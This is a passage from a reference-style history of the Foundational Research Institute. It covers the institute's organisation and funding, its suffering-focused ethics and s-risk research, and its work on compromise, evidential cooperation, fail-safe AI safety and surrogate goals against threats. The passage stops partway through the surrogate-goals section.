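# The Foundational Research Institute and its published research, 2013 to 2019

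## What the institute was, who wrote for it and how it published

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a small research group that worked from 2013 to 2020 on how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. It was part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. Its researchers wrote about ethics, consciousness and game theory, and increasingly about artificial intelligence. In March 2020 the group took its current name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR's online archive holds FRI's essays, papers and blog posts.

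The term *suffering-focused ethics* comes up often in FRI's research. It covers moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most people who hold such views think other things matter too. Gloor described the group's own version in *Our Mission*, FRI's page about itself. In this version, large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, such as torture or severe depression, but happiness and people's life goals still have value.

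An *s-risk*, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The definition comes from a 2016 essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. All the factory farming in history falls below this threshold, since it is part of the suffering on Earth so far. Gloor's example of what would meet the threshold was something like factory farming scaled up with space travel and perhaps superhuman AI.

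Gloor wrote that if FRI's staff became confident that further research would not change their view of what to do, they would stop researching and spend the remaining money on carrying out their own recommendations.

### From a personal website to a London office

The institute grew out of essays by Brian Tomasik. In June 2006, as a student at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, he wrote to David Pearce, the author of *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which calls for biotechnology to phase out suffering in all living things. Pearce asked how he could get Tomasik to start a website and soon reserved a domain for him. Tomasik recounts this in the site's *History of This Website*. Until that year he had been, in his words, "a very ordinary utilitarian" who thought it a moral priority to create new happiness. During 2006 he came to think that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of an experience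 like torture. In 2008 he changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". By 2013 it had about 145 unique page views a day.

On 11 July 2013 Tomasik opened a Facebook poll to name a new organisation that would study future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, which Issa Rice began. FRI dates its founding to the same month. In October Tomasik left Microsoft, where he had worked on search ranking since 2009, to do research. He calls himself a cofounder in his CV, and an older version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page also lists Jonas Vollmer, later its co-executive director, and the moral psychologist Lucius Caviola as cofounders.

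The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists no expenses for the institute in 2013, when volunteers did all the work, and $28,422 in 2014. Tomasik raised the whole budget for 2015 himself and hired the first full-time employee.

From early on, FRI had a partner in Basel, GBS Switzerland. It was the Swiss chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German secular-humanist foundation, and had become a centre of effective altruism in the German-speaking countries. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) states on its transparency page that GBS Switzerland conducted research "in collaboration with" FRI in 2014. The two were hard to tell apart from outside. Brian Tomasik's author page on the GBS Switzerland website lists him as director of FRI, while a February 2015 item on the same page calls him "our researcher". In 2015 GBS Switzerland and a sister association, Effective Altruism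 Switzerland, carried out and paid for FRI's activities. That November GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF, a new charitable foundation in Basel, and the sister association dissolved in December.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page shortens the history by tracing CLR's origin to a project of EAF. FRI began as a volunteer effort centred on an American essayist and was more than two years old when EAF took over from GBS Switzerland.

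FRI's budget grew quickly under EAF. The two Swiss associations had spent 72,261 Swiss francs on FRI in 2015. For 2016, EAF's board assigned it 438,622 francs, half of all unrestricted donations. Earmarked gifts and other income brought FRI's total to about 567,000 francs. The 2015 figure is spending and the 2016 figure is income, so they are only roughly comparable, but FRI had clearly gone from a marginal part of the organisation to a central one. EAF's other projects at that point included Raising for Effective Giving, which collected donations from professional poker players, and Sentience Politics, which campaigned for animals.

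From 2018 the accounts have no separate figure for FRI, because the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) included it under a general heading, "EAF core". EAF also stopped letting donors earmark gifts for single projects. For 2019, EAF budgeted $925,000 for the whole foundation and expected to employ the equivalent of 12 full-time staff. The budget covered FRI's research, fundraising for other charities, grantmaking and a ballot initiative on development aid in Zurich. EAF depended on a very small number of donors for 80% of its funding.

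By then the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was working mainly from Berlin, where it had moved into another foundation's offices in 2018. In 2019 it moved its headquarters to Primrose Hill in London, to be near other researchers there and in Oxford. Its plans for 2020 listed a London team of six and a budget of $994,000 for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time employees. The budget rose although the staff shrank, partly because the Berlin office had been free and London was expensive. In the same plans, EAF reported a two-year grant of $1 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder, and acknowledged that its research team had no lead researcher with academic experience and management skills. It hoped that Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics whom it had hired part-time in 2019, would fill the gap.

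The institute announced its new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), on 6 March 2020. It changed the name partly because its staff found the old one grandiose for such a small group (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. The Swiss Effective Altruism Foundation went into formal liquidation on 16 December 2024.

### Edited essays first, a blog from 2017

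During its first four years, FRI published edited essays on its main site and some academic papers, rather than blog posts. It wrote the essays for readers who shared its mission, but they did not need much background to follow them. The one blog close to FRI in that period was *Crucial Considerations*, whose domain dates from November 2014. The Timelines chronology lists it as an FRI blog, but EAF, whose predecessor ran it, lists it as a project of GBS Switzerland.

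FRI's own blog opened on 19 June 2017. Daniel, in *Launching the FRI blog*, explained how its posts would differ from the essays:

- They might assume knowledge of a field such as AI safety or decision theory.
- Researchers could post work that colleagues had not vetted, or that they themselves were quite unsure about.
- Some posts would only touch on FRI's core subjects, and some would be short.
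- The blog would carry news of the organisation as well as research, which the main site never had.
- Not every post would get the editing that main-site articles usually received.

Daniel wrote that not every FRI researcher agreed with every statement on the main site, but that the team's views usually clustered around the general picture there. A blog post represented only its author's views. When CLR took over the blog, it kept a notice on some posts that researchers there "are free to explore their own ideas". One 2018 post on decision theory opens with a warning that its author wrote it for internal discussion and that it is "half-baked and unpolished". A 2017 post is a discussion between Lukas Gloor and Tobias Baumann about what intelligence and tool use are.

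Researchers' work also appeared outside the blog. Several researchers kept their personal websites, and Daniel promised to repost anything related to current staff's research on the blog so that readers could follow one blog instead of many. Suitable posts also went to the Effective Altruism Forum. FRI already posted on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, and on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a more technical venue. The same text could therefore appear in two or three places.

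Journal papers were fewer and covered a wide range of fields. Caspar Oesterheld published on game theory in *Theory and Decision* in 2018 and on decision theory in *Synthese* in 2019. Simon Knutsson and Christian Munthe's 2017 paper on animals whose sentience is uncertain appeared in the *Journal of Agricultural and Environmental Ethics*.

### The authors

Tomasik wrote most of what FRI published in 2013 and 2014. He wrote about compromise between people with different values, the danger of an AI arms race between governments, and whether simple computer programs might have experiences that matter morally. He also wrote advice for fellow altruists. "Education Matters for Altruism" warned young activists not to neglect learning in order to do more good right away, and "Against Wishful Thinking" argued that over-hopeful beliefs about the lives of wild animals or humanity's future can make suffering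 worse. He later stepped back to an unpaid advisory role.

As the staff grew, they specialized by subject. Lukas Gloor wrote mostly about ethics and what people who care about suffering should prioritize. His essays include "Tranquilism" (2017), about a theory that pleasure is valuable only as a means to an end, and the s-risk essay he wrote with David Althaus, who later became president of EAF's board.

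Kaj Sotala worked on forecasting AI. In 2017 he reviewed research on human expertise and intelligence to ask how far an AI could surpass people and how easily it could get there. He also held a $20,000 grant from the first round of grants made by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, in 2015. It funded a project on whether AI systems could learn concepts, including moral ones, in the way humans do. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, gave Sotala's affiliation as FRI, but the grant's own page, the Future of Life Institute's *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning* (2023), gives it as Theiss Research. The grant supported a researcher who was at FRI, but it may not have been part of FRI's income.

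Oesterheld was a researcher at FRI from 2016 to 2018 and the most technical of the group. He worked on decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, and especially on cases where one agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. This led to his long 2017 paper on cooperating with distant agents in a very large universe. Johannes Treutlein worked on related problems, and both posted on a blog called *The Universe from an Intentional Stance*.

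Tobias Baumann wrote the "S-risk FAQ" in 2017, then a post on using surrogate goals to deflect threats. His 2019 post "Risk factors for s-risks" looks for conditions that make s-risks more likely or worse, rather than trying to predict particular scenarios. Max Daniel launched the blog. He also gave a talk on s-risks at the 2017 effective altruism conference in Boston and published the notes.

Others contributed less in these years. Simon Knutsson is a philosopher of value whose Stockholm University page lists risks of astronomical future suffering among his main interests. In 2018, EAF hired Anni Leskelä, who studied philosophy and neuroscience in Helsinki. Daniel Kokotajlo, later CLR's lead researcher, first appears in the archive in 2019 with a post on what goes wrong when agents rush to make commitments before their rivals do.

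Many of these people stayed connected to the organisation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's current *Team* page lists Daniel and Baumann among the trustees and Tomasik, Oesterheld, Kokotajlo and Vollmer among the advisors.

### How much they published

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, which serves as the archive, lists 139 outputs from 2009 to 2026. Just over half of them, 71, are dated 2013 to 2019.

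| Year | Entries | Main subjects and forms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 11 | Essays on compromise, AI arms races and acting under uncertainty |
| 2014 | 7 | Machine consciousness, AI and future suffering, cooperation |
| 2015 | 7 | Mostly short pages on open questions in ethics |
| 2016 | 9 | Suffering-focused ethics, s-risks, priorities in AI safety |
| 2017 | 21 | Papers, new blog posts and reposts |
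| 2018 | 9 | Decision theory, threats, priorities |
| 2019 | 7 | Forum posts and journal papers |

These numbers are only a guide to activity. CLR compiled the list afterwards, so several unsigned pages from 2015 are now credited to "Center on Long-Term Risk", a name first used in 2020. Two other items, Tomasik's 2009 paper on wild-animal suffering and a 2011 essay on space colonisation, are older than the institute. The archive also includes work that was published elsewhere and written only partly by FRI. For example, a 2019 article in the journal *Foresight* on the long-term paths civilisation might take has fourteen authors, including Sotala.

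The institute's output did peak in 2017, but the archive's 21 entries for that year overstate it. Three of them first appeared on the blog *The Universe from an Intentional Stance*. Another three are Oesterheld's paper on distant cooperation, a colleague's short summary of it, and a page that collects resources on the idea.

The low count for 2019 has a different explanation. EAF's staff wrote a good deal more that year than they published, circulating nine internal articles and working papers among the participants in their research workshops. In their review of the year, they listed written output first among their mistakes. They were satisfied with the internal drafts but had fallen short of their goals for finished work that they could publish or at least share with peers.

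## The case for giving priority to suffering

In *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), Gloor collected four intuitions rather than starting from a finished moral theory, and argued that any one of them can give a person reason to make suffering their main moral concern. A reader can accept one, reject the other three, and also value things other than reducing suffering.

### Four intuitions

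One intuition is that helping those who already exist matters more than adding happy people to the world. Gloor imagines two planets. One is empty, and a traveller could fill it with a million happy beings. On the other, a thousand beings live in misery, and the traveller could give them the means to live happily. Many people would fly to the miserable planet first, although they could create a thousand times as many happy lives on the empty one. Most people don't discount potential suffering in this way. They would rather see a thousand existing beings go from happy to miserable than see a million new miserable beings come into existence.

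Later survey evidence supports only part of this. Lucius Caviola, David Althaus and two colleagues reported experiments on such judgments in *The psychology of population ethics*. Participants thought a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall, which fits Gloor's general outlook. But they also thought that creating new happy people was good, not just neutral. Gloor acknowledges in his notes that the neutral view also has theoretical problems. If adding a happy child is neutral, adding a very happy child seems no better than adding a fairly happy one.

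Another intuition is that nothing can make up for suffering as bad as torture. Gloor offers a choice between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. Some people would take the torture and the bliss, but Gloor replies that they might still hesitate to make that trade for others. Someone at the beach may happily walk over hot sand to reach the sea. It is much less obvious that anyone should switch on a computer that creates isolated moments of experience, with 10% of its capacity going to burning feet and 90% to swimming, and no memory linking the two. The isolated moments lack the craving and the plan that make the pain worthwhile for the person on the beach. This is a good reason not to use people's choices about their own lives to decide how much happiness would outweigh suffering across the whole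 world, but it does not prove that no amount of swimming could outweigh the pain of burning feet.

Gloor also describes a thousand Buddhist monks meditating, all perfectly content. Their temple will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all, and nobody can prevent it. Pressing a button would fill the temple with a harmless drug that causes extreme euphoria. Pressing it seems nice but hardly urgent, whereas turning the mild suffering of a thousand people into agony would obviously be terrible. Gloor takes this to suggest that happiness consists of the absence of suffering. He grants in a note that some of the example's force may come from a bias towards leaving things as they are, since taking euphoria away from monks who already had it might seem bad.

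The last intuition is that other values have diminishing returns. Suppose ten billion people live in perfect happiness, and we could multiply the population by a billion, but everyone would then have a life that is worth living and includes some strong suffering. Most people would probably decline, but many would welcome a doubling of the population if everyone stayed perfectly happy. Gloor infers that they value extra happy lives, but less and less as the numbers grow. They do not seem to discount extra lives of extreme suffering in the same way. He admits that it is hard to build this into a theory without drawing arbitrary lines.

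### Tranquilism

*Tranquilism* (Gloor 2017) develops the thought behind the monks example into a theory of well-being. Gloor posted it as a draft that he planned to submit to a philosophy journal. According to the theory, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if they have no craving for change, and the stronger the craving, the worse the moment. A craving is a conscious need for the current experience to be different. It can come from thinking about something absent, as when a smoker wants a cigarette, or from noticing something unpleasant, such as a shoe that pinches.

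Hedonism, the main rival theory, ranks experiences from very unpleasant to very pleasant, with a neutral range in the middle, and counts every step up as an improvement. Gloor's scale stops at freedom from craving, so deep meditation, absorption in a video game and intense pleasure can all be perfect. For Gloor, pleasure is still useful because it fills the mind and temporarily drives out hunger, boredom and worry, but someone who is already content is no worse off without it.

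Gloor discusses a person lying in bed at three in the morning, warm and half asleep, who learns that they could have the most intense pleasure of their life nearby. They would have to walk through the cold for a minute to get it, and after two hours they would go back to sleep and forget it all. By hedonist standards, the trip looks well worth it. Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed, unless the person starts to crave the pleasure or has made a goal of experiencing as much pleasure as possible. Such a goal differs from a craving in that a person can have it while unconscious. Tranquilism leaves open whether achieving such a goal has value of its own.

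Gloor finds some support for his theory in pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but are not bothered by it. If there is no moral reason to prevent such pain, then perhaps ordinary pain is bad because of the craving to be rid of it. This supports the theory's account of suffering, but a hedonist could accept it and still hold that pleasure is good in itself. Gloor agrees that neuroscience cannot settle that question.

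Gloor responds to the obvious counterexamples, such as holding one's newborn child for the first time, by arguing that much of their value comes from what they mean in a person's life. If the same feeling came from false memories, with no real child, the experience would lose much of its appeal. That seems right, but many people would think the feeling still had some value, whereas under tranquilism its only value is in keeping cravings away. Gloor acknowledges that people who are often motivated by excited anticipation, or who rarely have strong cravings, may find the theory less convincing.

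### From values to priorities

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016) applied these views about value to the question of what to work on to improve the long-term future. Most discussion of that future concerned existential risks, which include human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The paper compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. A few tickets lead to utopia, others to great happiness with some serious suffering, and the worst to suffering on an unprecedented scale. The more someone cares about suffering compared with happiness, the less attractive the lottery is. Someone who gives priority to suffering should therefore try to reduce the number of terrible tickets before buying more.

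An s-risk need not make the future bad by everyone's standards. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already has 10^35 happy ones. They count this as an s-risk even though the happy beings would outnumber the unhappy ones ten billion to one. The essay's 2019 revision changed the definition to require that the amount of suffering be significant compared with the future suffering that people can expect and might influence. The threshold therefore depends on one's forecast.

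Althaus and Gloor pointed out that a powerful AI with no concern for suffering could create suffering minds whenever this helped it reach its goals even slightly. It might use them as workers, or simulate the Earth's past in enough detail for the simulated creatures to suffer. Any particular scenario may be unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens is higher. The same reasoning applies to accidental happiness, as they admitted, so it cannot show by itself that the future will be bad. They expected more happiness than suffering overall, but rejected the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had given them in conversation.

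They also thought that avoiding the worst outcomes might be easier than achieving a near-perfect future, and FRI was the only organisation working mainly on the problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* is more cautious about the size of the opportunity. It grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which weakens the case for prioritising them if one expects a flourishing civilisation to be enormously valuable.

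Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, separated the moral part of this disagreement from the factual part with two ratios. Let N be the number of units of good that a person needs to outweigh one unit of bad. Let E be the number of units of bad that they expect for each unit of good in the future. The future looks net negative to them when

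N × E > 1.

Take a purely illustrative person with N = 1,000 and E = 1/100. They expect one unit of bad for every 100 units of good, but they would need 1,000 units of good to make up for it. N × E is 10, so the future looks net negative to them even though they expect a hundred times more good than bad. Someone with the same forecast and N = 10 gets 0.1 and a positive future. So does someone who keeps N = 1,000 but accepts the million-to-one forecast, which gives 0.001. (Althaus usually writes the second ratio as goods to bads. The illustrative person's forecast is then 100:1, and the comparison is simply whether N is larger.)

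To measure N, Althaus proposed asking people how many humans would have to live in a utopia before they would create a new world where 100 others suffer extremely. An answer of 100,000 corresponds to N = 1,000, at least for that kind of suffering and that kind of good life. The same person may give a very different answer about other kinds. Someone might require many years of flourishing to make up for a minute of torture, yet accept a week of depression for one good hour. Happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, so the claim that one matters a thousand times more than the other means little until we know what the person is comparing. The formula also doesn't settle which project to work on, since someone with a positive view of the future might still work on s-risks because so few others do.

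Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, worked out the consequences for a wider group of moral views. A view is downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. These can include inequality or rights violations as well as suffering. Gloor estimated that a view qualifies if it treats reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times more important than creating the best possible happiness.

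Gloor asks the reader to suppose that 10% of possible futures continue much like today, with suffering confined to the Earth, and that another 10% involve space colonisation that fills many worlds with suffering. Cutting the chance of the second kind by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning every future of the first kind into a paradise free of suffering, because the scale is so much larger. The example depends on the colonisation scenario having a meaningful probability, and Gloor thought outcomes that bad were very rare.

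Gloor's most contentious conclusion, which he held tentatively, was that work to prevent extinction from biological or nuclear catastrophes was unpromising for downside-focused views and possibly harmful. If humanity dies out, it cannot spread suffering through space. He put the chance that a large catastrophe of this kind would only delay space colonisation at roughly 80 to 93%, since survivors would probably rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make colonisation about 10 to 20% more likely. It would also make the world more stable, which lowers s-risks, but he thought this effect was probably smaller. He was not very confident, and the estimate depends on difficult guesses about what a rebuilt civilisation would be like. AI was an exception, because an AI that destroyed humanity might colonise space itself.

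One common reply is that survival keeps our options open. If our descendants decide after careful thought that suffering matters most, they can choose not to colonise space. Gloor answered that a future run by careful and compassionate people needs the least protection. Most of the suffering he worried about would come from futures in which such people had lost control. He thought the reply still had some force because our descendants will know more than we do. But it could not, in his view, make preventing extinction the top priority for someone who gives only a small probability to views that favour doing so.

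### Which systems can suffer

The possible scale of future suffering depends heavily on whether computer programs can suffer. Tomasik thought that they could, because he did not regard consciousness as an extra ingredient that brains have and programs lack. He compared consciousness to life, which biologists can explain through processes such as reproduction and metabolism without looking for a separate essence. Similarly, he thought "consciousness" was a loose word for many processes in the brain. This is a form of functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Tomasik has also called his position eliminativism, since it drops consciousness as a separate thing, though he does not deny that creatures suffer.

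On this view there is no sharp line between minds that matter and mere machinery. In a 2014 paper, "Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?", Tomasik argued that programs that learn from numerical rewards and penalties resemble animals learning from reward and punishment closely enough to have a very small but nonzero moral importance. He also wrote about "suffering subroutines", processes inside a larger program that might themselves suffer. A tiny weight per program could add up to a great deal if a future civilisation ran enough of them. Gloor did not think the case for s-risks required certainty that digital minds can suffer. Even a 5% chance would matter given how many there could be, and if only some other material can support consciousness, an AI might use that instead.

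Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that looks for a mathematical description of conscious experience, criticized this view in July 2017. His essay *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* also appeared on his institute's site as *Against Functionalism*. He praised FRI for taking suffering seriously but thought its account of consciousness would prevent it from reaching its goal. He drew mostly on Tomasik's writings for evidence.

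Johnson objected that Tomasik's account gives people no way to settle disagreements about what suffers. Tomasik believed that animals suffer a great deal, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher with a similar computational view of the mind, was confident that animals are not conscious at all. If the view could not be used to settle whether a dog suffers, Johnson saw little hope of using it to settle the question for an AI that is nothing like an animal. He also thought it dangerous to believe both that eliminating suffering is critically important and that each person must define suffering for themselves, because together these beliefs could justify almost anything. He added that, in his experience, FRI's staff had always been thoughtful and cooperative.

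Johnson's deepest objection is that if there is no objective fact about which computation a physical system carries out, as Tomasik himself had written, there can be no objective fact about whether the system suffers. For example, under some contrived interpretation, the movements of the kernels in a shaken bag of popcorn match the steps of a program that simulates a person being tortured, but under other interpretations they do not.

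Max Daniel, then FRI's executive director, replied that the concept of a table is just as vague, and nobody thinks this stops us from talking about tables. Johnson answered that we rarely need to apply the word "table" to anything very unfamiliar, whereas FRI wanted to talk about suffering in simulated brains and video game characters. Tomasik replied that some interpretations of a physical system are more natural and useful than others. This deals reasonably well with the popcorn, since the supposed computation comes from the contrived interpretation rather than from the popcorn itself. It helps less with a reinforcement learner, where people can agree on what the program computes and still disagree about whether it suffers. Johnson acknowledged that his own alternative was an unproven research programme.

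Another FRI researcher objected that Johnson had overestimated how much depended on Tomasik's metaphysics. None of the three papers this researcher was then working on assumed that metaphysics, and the four intuitions do not assume it either. Johnson's criticism bears more on how much artificial suffering there might be and how anyone would recognise it than on whether suffering should have priority.

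### The empty world

Many people think that enough happiness can outweigh suffering. Most of us accept some pain for the sake of things we enjoy, and are glad to be alive despite bad days. Negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering, gives no weight to happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that, on this view, a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do so, because an empty world contains no suffering.

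Milder versions of the view still face some of these problems, as Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, argued in his 2013 essay "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian". A theory that gives suffering more weight than people do in their own lives can reject an arrangement that everyone affected would judge better for themselves. If no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond some threshold, then a tiny increase in pain at that threshold must make an enormous moral difference. Gloor admits in a 2016 essay that threshold views face difficulties of this sort.

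The problem of the empty world also arises for views held by FRI's authors. In Gloor's theory, being unconscious is as good as the best experiences, because an unconscious person has no cravings. He wrote that an empty world is, in a sense, better than one with many happy beings and a few suffering ones. Knutsson, who wrote for FRI in 2016, goes further and holds that the best possible population size is zero.

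Gloor answered that well-being is only one part of morality. Existing people have goals, and most want to keep living and want humanity to continue. Respect for those goals, and the benefits of cooperating with people who hold other values, can override a judgment based on well-being alone. In his 2018 essay he wrote that people with downside-focused views should not increase extinction risks, and that reducing those risks could be part of a fair compromise.

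This is a good answer to the charge that FRI's ethics recommends killing everyone, but a weaker one to someone who thinks trillions of happy future lives would be a great good. Gloor's theory still implies that nobody is worse off if those lives never begin, and that creating them has no value in itself. He responded that every theory of population ethics has some counterintuitive result. That is a reason not to dismiss his theory out of hand, but not a reason to prefer it to its rivals.

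In the 2025 article *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, Kious argues against giving suffering any special moral significance. He understands suffering as distress about threats to something a person cares about. This is narrower than Gloor's idea of a craving, so his argument does not directly apply to tranquilism.

Gloor later moved away from ranking whole worlds by their value. In a note to his 2018 essay, which he last updated in 2021, he suggested that existing people should shape the future according to their own goals, while morality limits what they may do when they create new beings. He developed the idea in *Population ethics without axiology*, which no longer starts by seeking a general theory of value.

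## Research on AI failures, threats and cooperation

Few people give suffering as much weight as FRI's authors did, so the authors could not expect to shape the long-term future alone. They wrote a good deal about how agents with different goals can avoid conflict, and how to limit the damage when something goes badly wrong anyway.

### Trading instead of fighting

In the month FRI was founded, *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) described a hypothetical race between two groups to build the first artificial general intelligence, with the winner controlling everything humanity could ever reach. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an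 expected value of 50 for each.

But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. If each side values this deal at about 60, both should prefer it to a gamble worth 50. The gain comes from diminishing returns, since each side can satisfy its most important wishes first and these don't fully conflict.

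Tomasik also considered a race that the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, so they accept nothing below 80 and the welfarists nothing below 20. He assumed that if the welfarists get W, the ecologists can get at most 100 − W²/100. He then applied the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Both sides do better than they would by fighting, but the weaker side still gets much less of what it wants.

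Some agents have no reason to compromise. Someone who thinks that a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size would get only a quarter of the maximum value from half the universe's matter, so they would rather take a 50% chance of getting all of it. People with sacred values may become less willing to compromise when someone offers them money. If two sides want completely incompatible things and don't mind risk, getting half for sure is worth as much to each of them as a 50% chance of getting everything.

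Enforcement is a more general problem, because nobody can make a side that controls everything keep its promises. Tomasik thought the best time to divide up the future was before anyone colonised space, because distant regions would find it very hard to check on each other. A single round of talks across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, would take 110 million years. He called for urgent research on ways to make compromise work under such conditions.

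### Cooperating without contact

Oesterheld's 2017 paper, "Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making", describes a kind of trade that needs neither enforcement nor communication. The simplest version involves two exact copies of the same person in separate rooms. Each can pay $1 to give the other $10. Since they reason identically, they will almost certainly make the same choice, so each can expect to gain $9 by paying and nothing by not paying. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term *superrationality* for cooperation based on this reasoning.

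Oesterheld extended the argument in steps:

1. The universe is probably very large or infinite, so it contains vast numbers of civilisations that can never affect one another.
2. Some of their inhabitants make decisions much as we do but have different values, and some care about what happens far away, including here.
3. If I decide to help other value systems when it costs me little, this is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere decide the same way and help mine.
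4. So I should help them, and can expect everyone to gain.

For someone who cares mostly about suffering, this might mean giving up a small advantage to avoid ruining something that many other people value.

The reasoners don't have to be exact copies. Let p be the probability that the other agent helps given that I help, and q the probability that it helps given that I don't. With the payoffs above, helping is worth 10p − 1 to me on average and not helping is worth 10q, so helping is better whenever p − q is greater than 0.1.

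A causal decision theorist can accept the first two steps and agree that my choice is evidence about what others do, but rejects the fourth step. On this view, only the effects of an action can count in its favour. My choice doesn't affect whether a distant agent helps, so I give up 1 and cause nothing good for myself in return. Under evidential decision theory, people should instead choose the action that would be the best news. Johannes Treutlein notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) that functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory also take this kind of evidence into account, so the argument doesn't depend on evidential decision theory alone.

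Even someone who accepts the reasoning has to guess at the numbers, because nobody can observe what distant civilisations value or how closely their decisions match ours. If p and q are nearly equal, the case for helping disappears. The idea later became known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Treutlein wrote that it could have important implications for what altruists should prioritise, and that if the possible gains are vast, it matters more that AI systems share the views on decision theory that humans would reach on careful reflection.

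Oesterheld also worked on smaller versions of these problems. In "Robust program equilibrium" (2018), he studied programs that can read each other's code before playing a game. He proposed one that usually simulates its opponent and copies the result, but occasionally cooperates without running a simulation so that the simulations don't go on forever. His 2019 paper on approval-directed agents, which try to get the best rating from an overseer, showed that such an agent's behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own.

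### Making failures less terrible

Most work on AI safety aims to make AI do what people want. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) pointed out that the amount of suffering could vary enormously even among futures in which an uncontrolled AI destroys humanity. He proposed identifying the worst outcomes and avoiding them, instead of putting all our effort into reaching one particular good future. Safeguards of this kind, called *fail-safe measures*, are meant to make a failure less terrible rather than to guarantee success.

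Suppose, for illustration, that AI development has a 50% chance of failing, and that 99 in 100 failures would cause 1 unit of suffering while the remaining one would cause 10,000. Reducing the chance of failure to 40% would cut the expected suffering from failures by a fifth. Turning half of the worst failures into ordinary ones would cut it by about half, without changing the chance of failure.

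Preventing the worst outcomes requires knowing in advance which failures would be the worst, and having a safeguard that still works after other safety measures have failed, even if those outcomes are easier to avoid than a near-perfect future is to reach. Gloor's original subtitle was "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention", but the copy that CLR now hosts has the more modest "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures".

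In 2017, Sotala and Gloor published *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* in the computer science journal *Informatica*. They argued that a superintelligent AI could itself be an s-risk or could help to avoid one. They also thought that some ordinary AI safety work would reduce s-risks, and that other safeguards might help specifically against them.

Tomasik was less sure that keeping AI under human control would reduce suffering. An uncontrolled AI might create suffering minds for its own purposes. But in a 2014 essay on AI and future suffering, he wrote that humans who kept control might also fill space with simulated worlds and other minds, some of which would suffer. He thought it unclear which outcome would be worse. This doubt weakens the case for ordinary AI safety work as a way to reduce suffering, but not the case for fail-safe measures, which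 can improve the uncontrolled outcome without making human control more likely.

Baumann later took up Gloor's proposal under the name "worst-case AI safety". In *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, he suggested research topics to support the concept, which he described as mostly theoretical. FRI's researchers developed one safeguard against threats in much more detail.

### Surrogate goals

A threat can end very badly even if nobody wants to carry it out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld's unpublished work from 2016 included a way to reduce this danger. Baumann published the idea on his website in December 2017, and FRI reposted it on its blog in February 2018.

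In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice therefore decides to care strongly about a *surrogate goal* that doesn't matter to her now, preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If it works, Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.

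As an illustration, suppose Bob demands 30 and Alice gives in 70% of the time. When she refuses, Bob carries out his threat, which loses him 5. Alice's losses are measured by what she originally cared about.

| | Without a surrogate goal | With a surrogate goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice gives in (70%) | Alice loses 30, Bob gains 30 | Alice loses 30, Bob gains 30 |
| Alice refuses (30%) | Alice loses 100, Bob loses 5 | Alice loses 0, Bob loses 5 |
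| Average | Alice loses 51, Bob gains 19.5 | Alice loses 21, Bob gains 19.5 |

Alice still loses money to extortion, but if Bob carries out a threat, she now loses nothing of real value. Bob does as well as before, so he has no reason to resist the change. Humans can't easily choose what to care about, so Baumann thought the method more realistic for AI systems. If an AI manages valuable resources and has learned what people care about, another AI might try to extort it by threatening to kill people.

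Several conditions have to hold for this to work:

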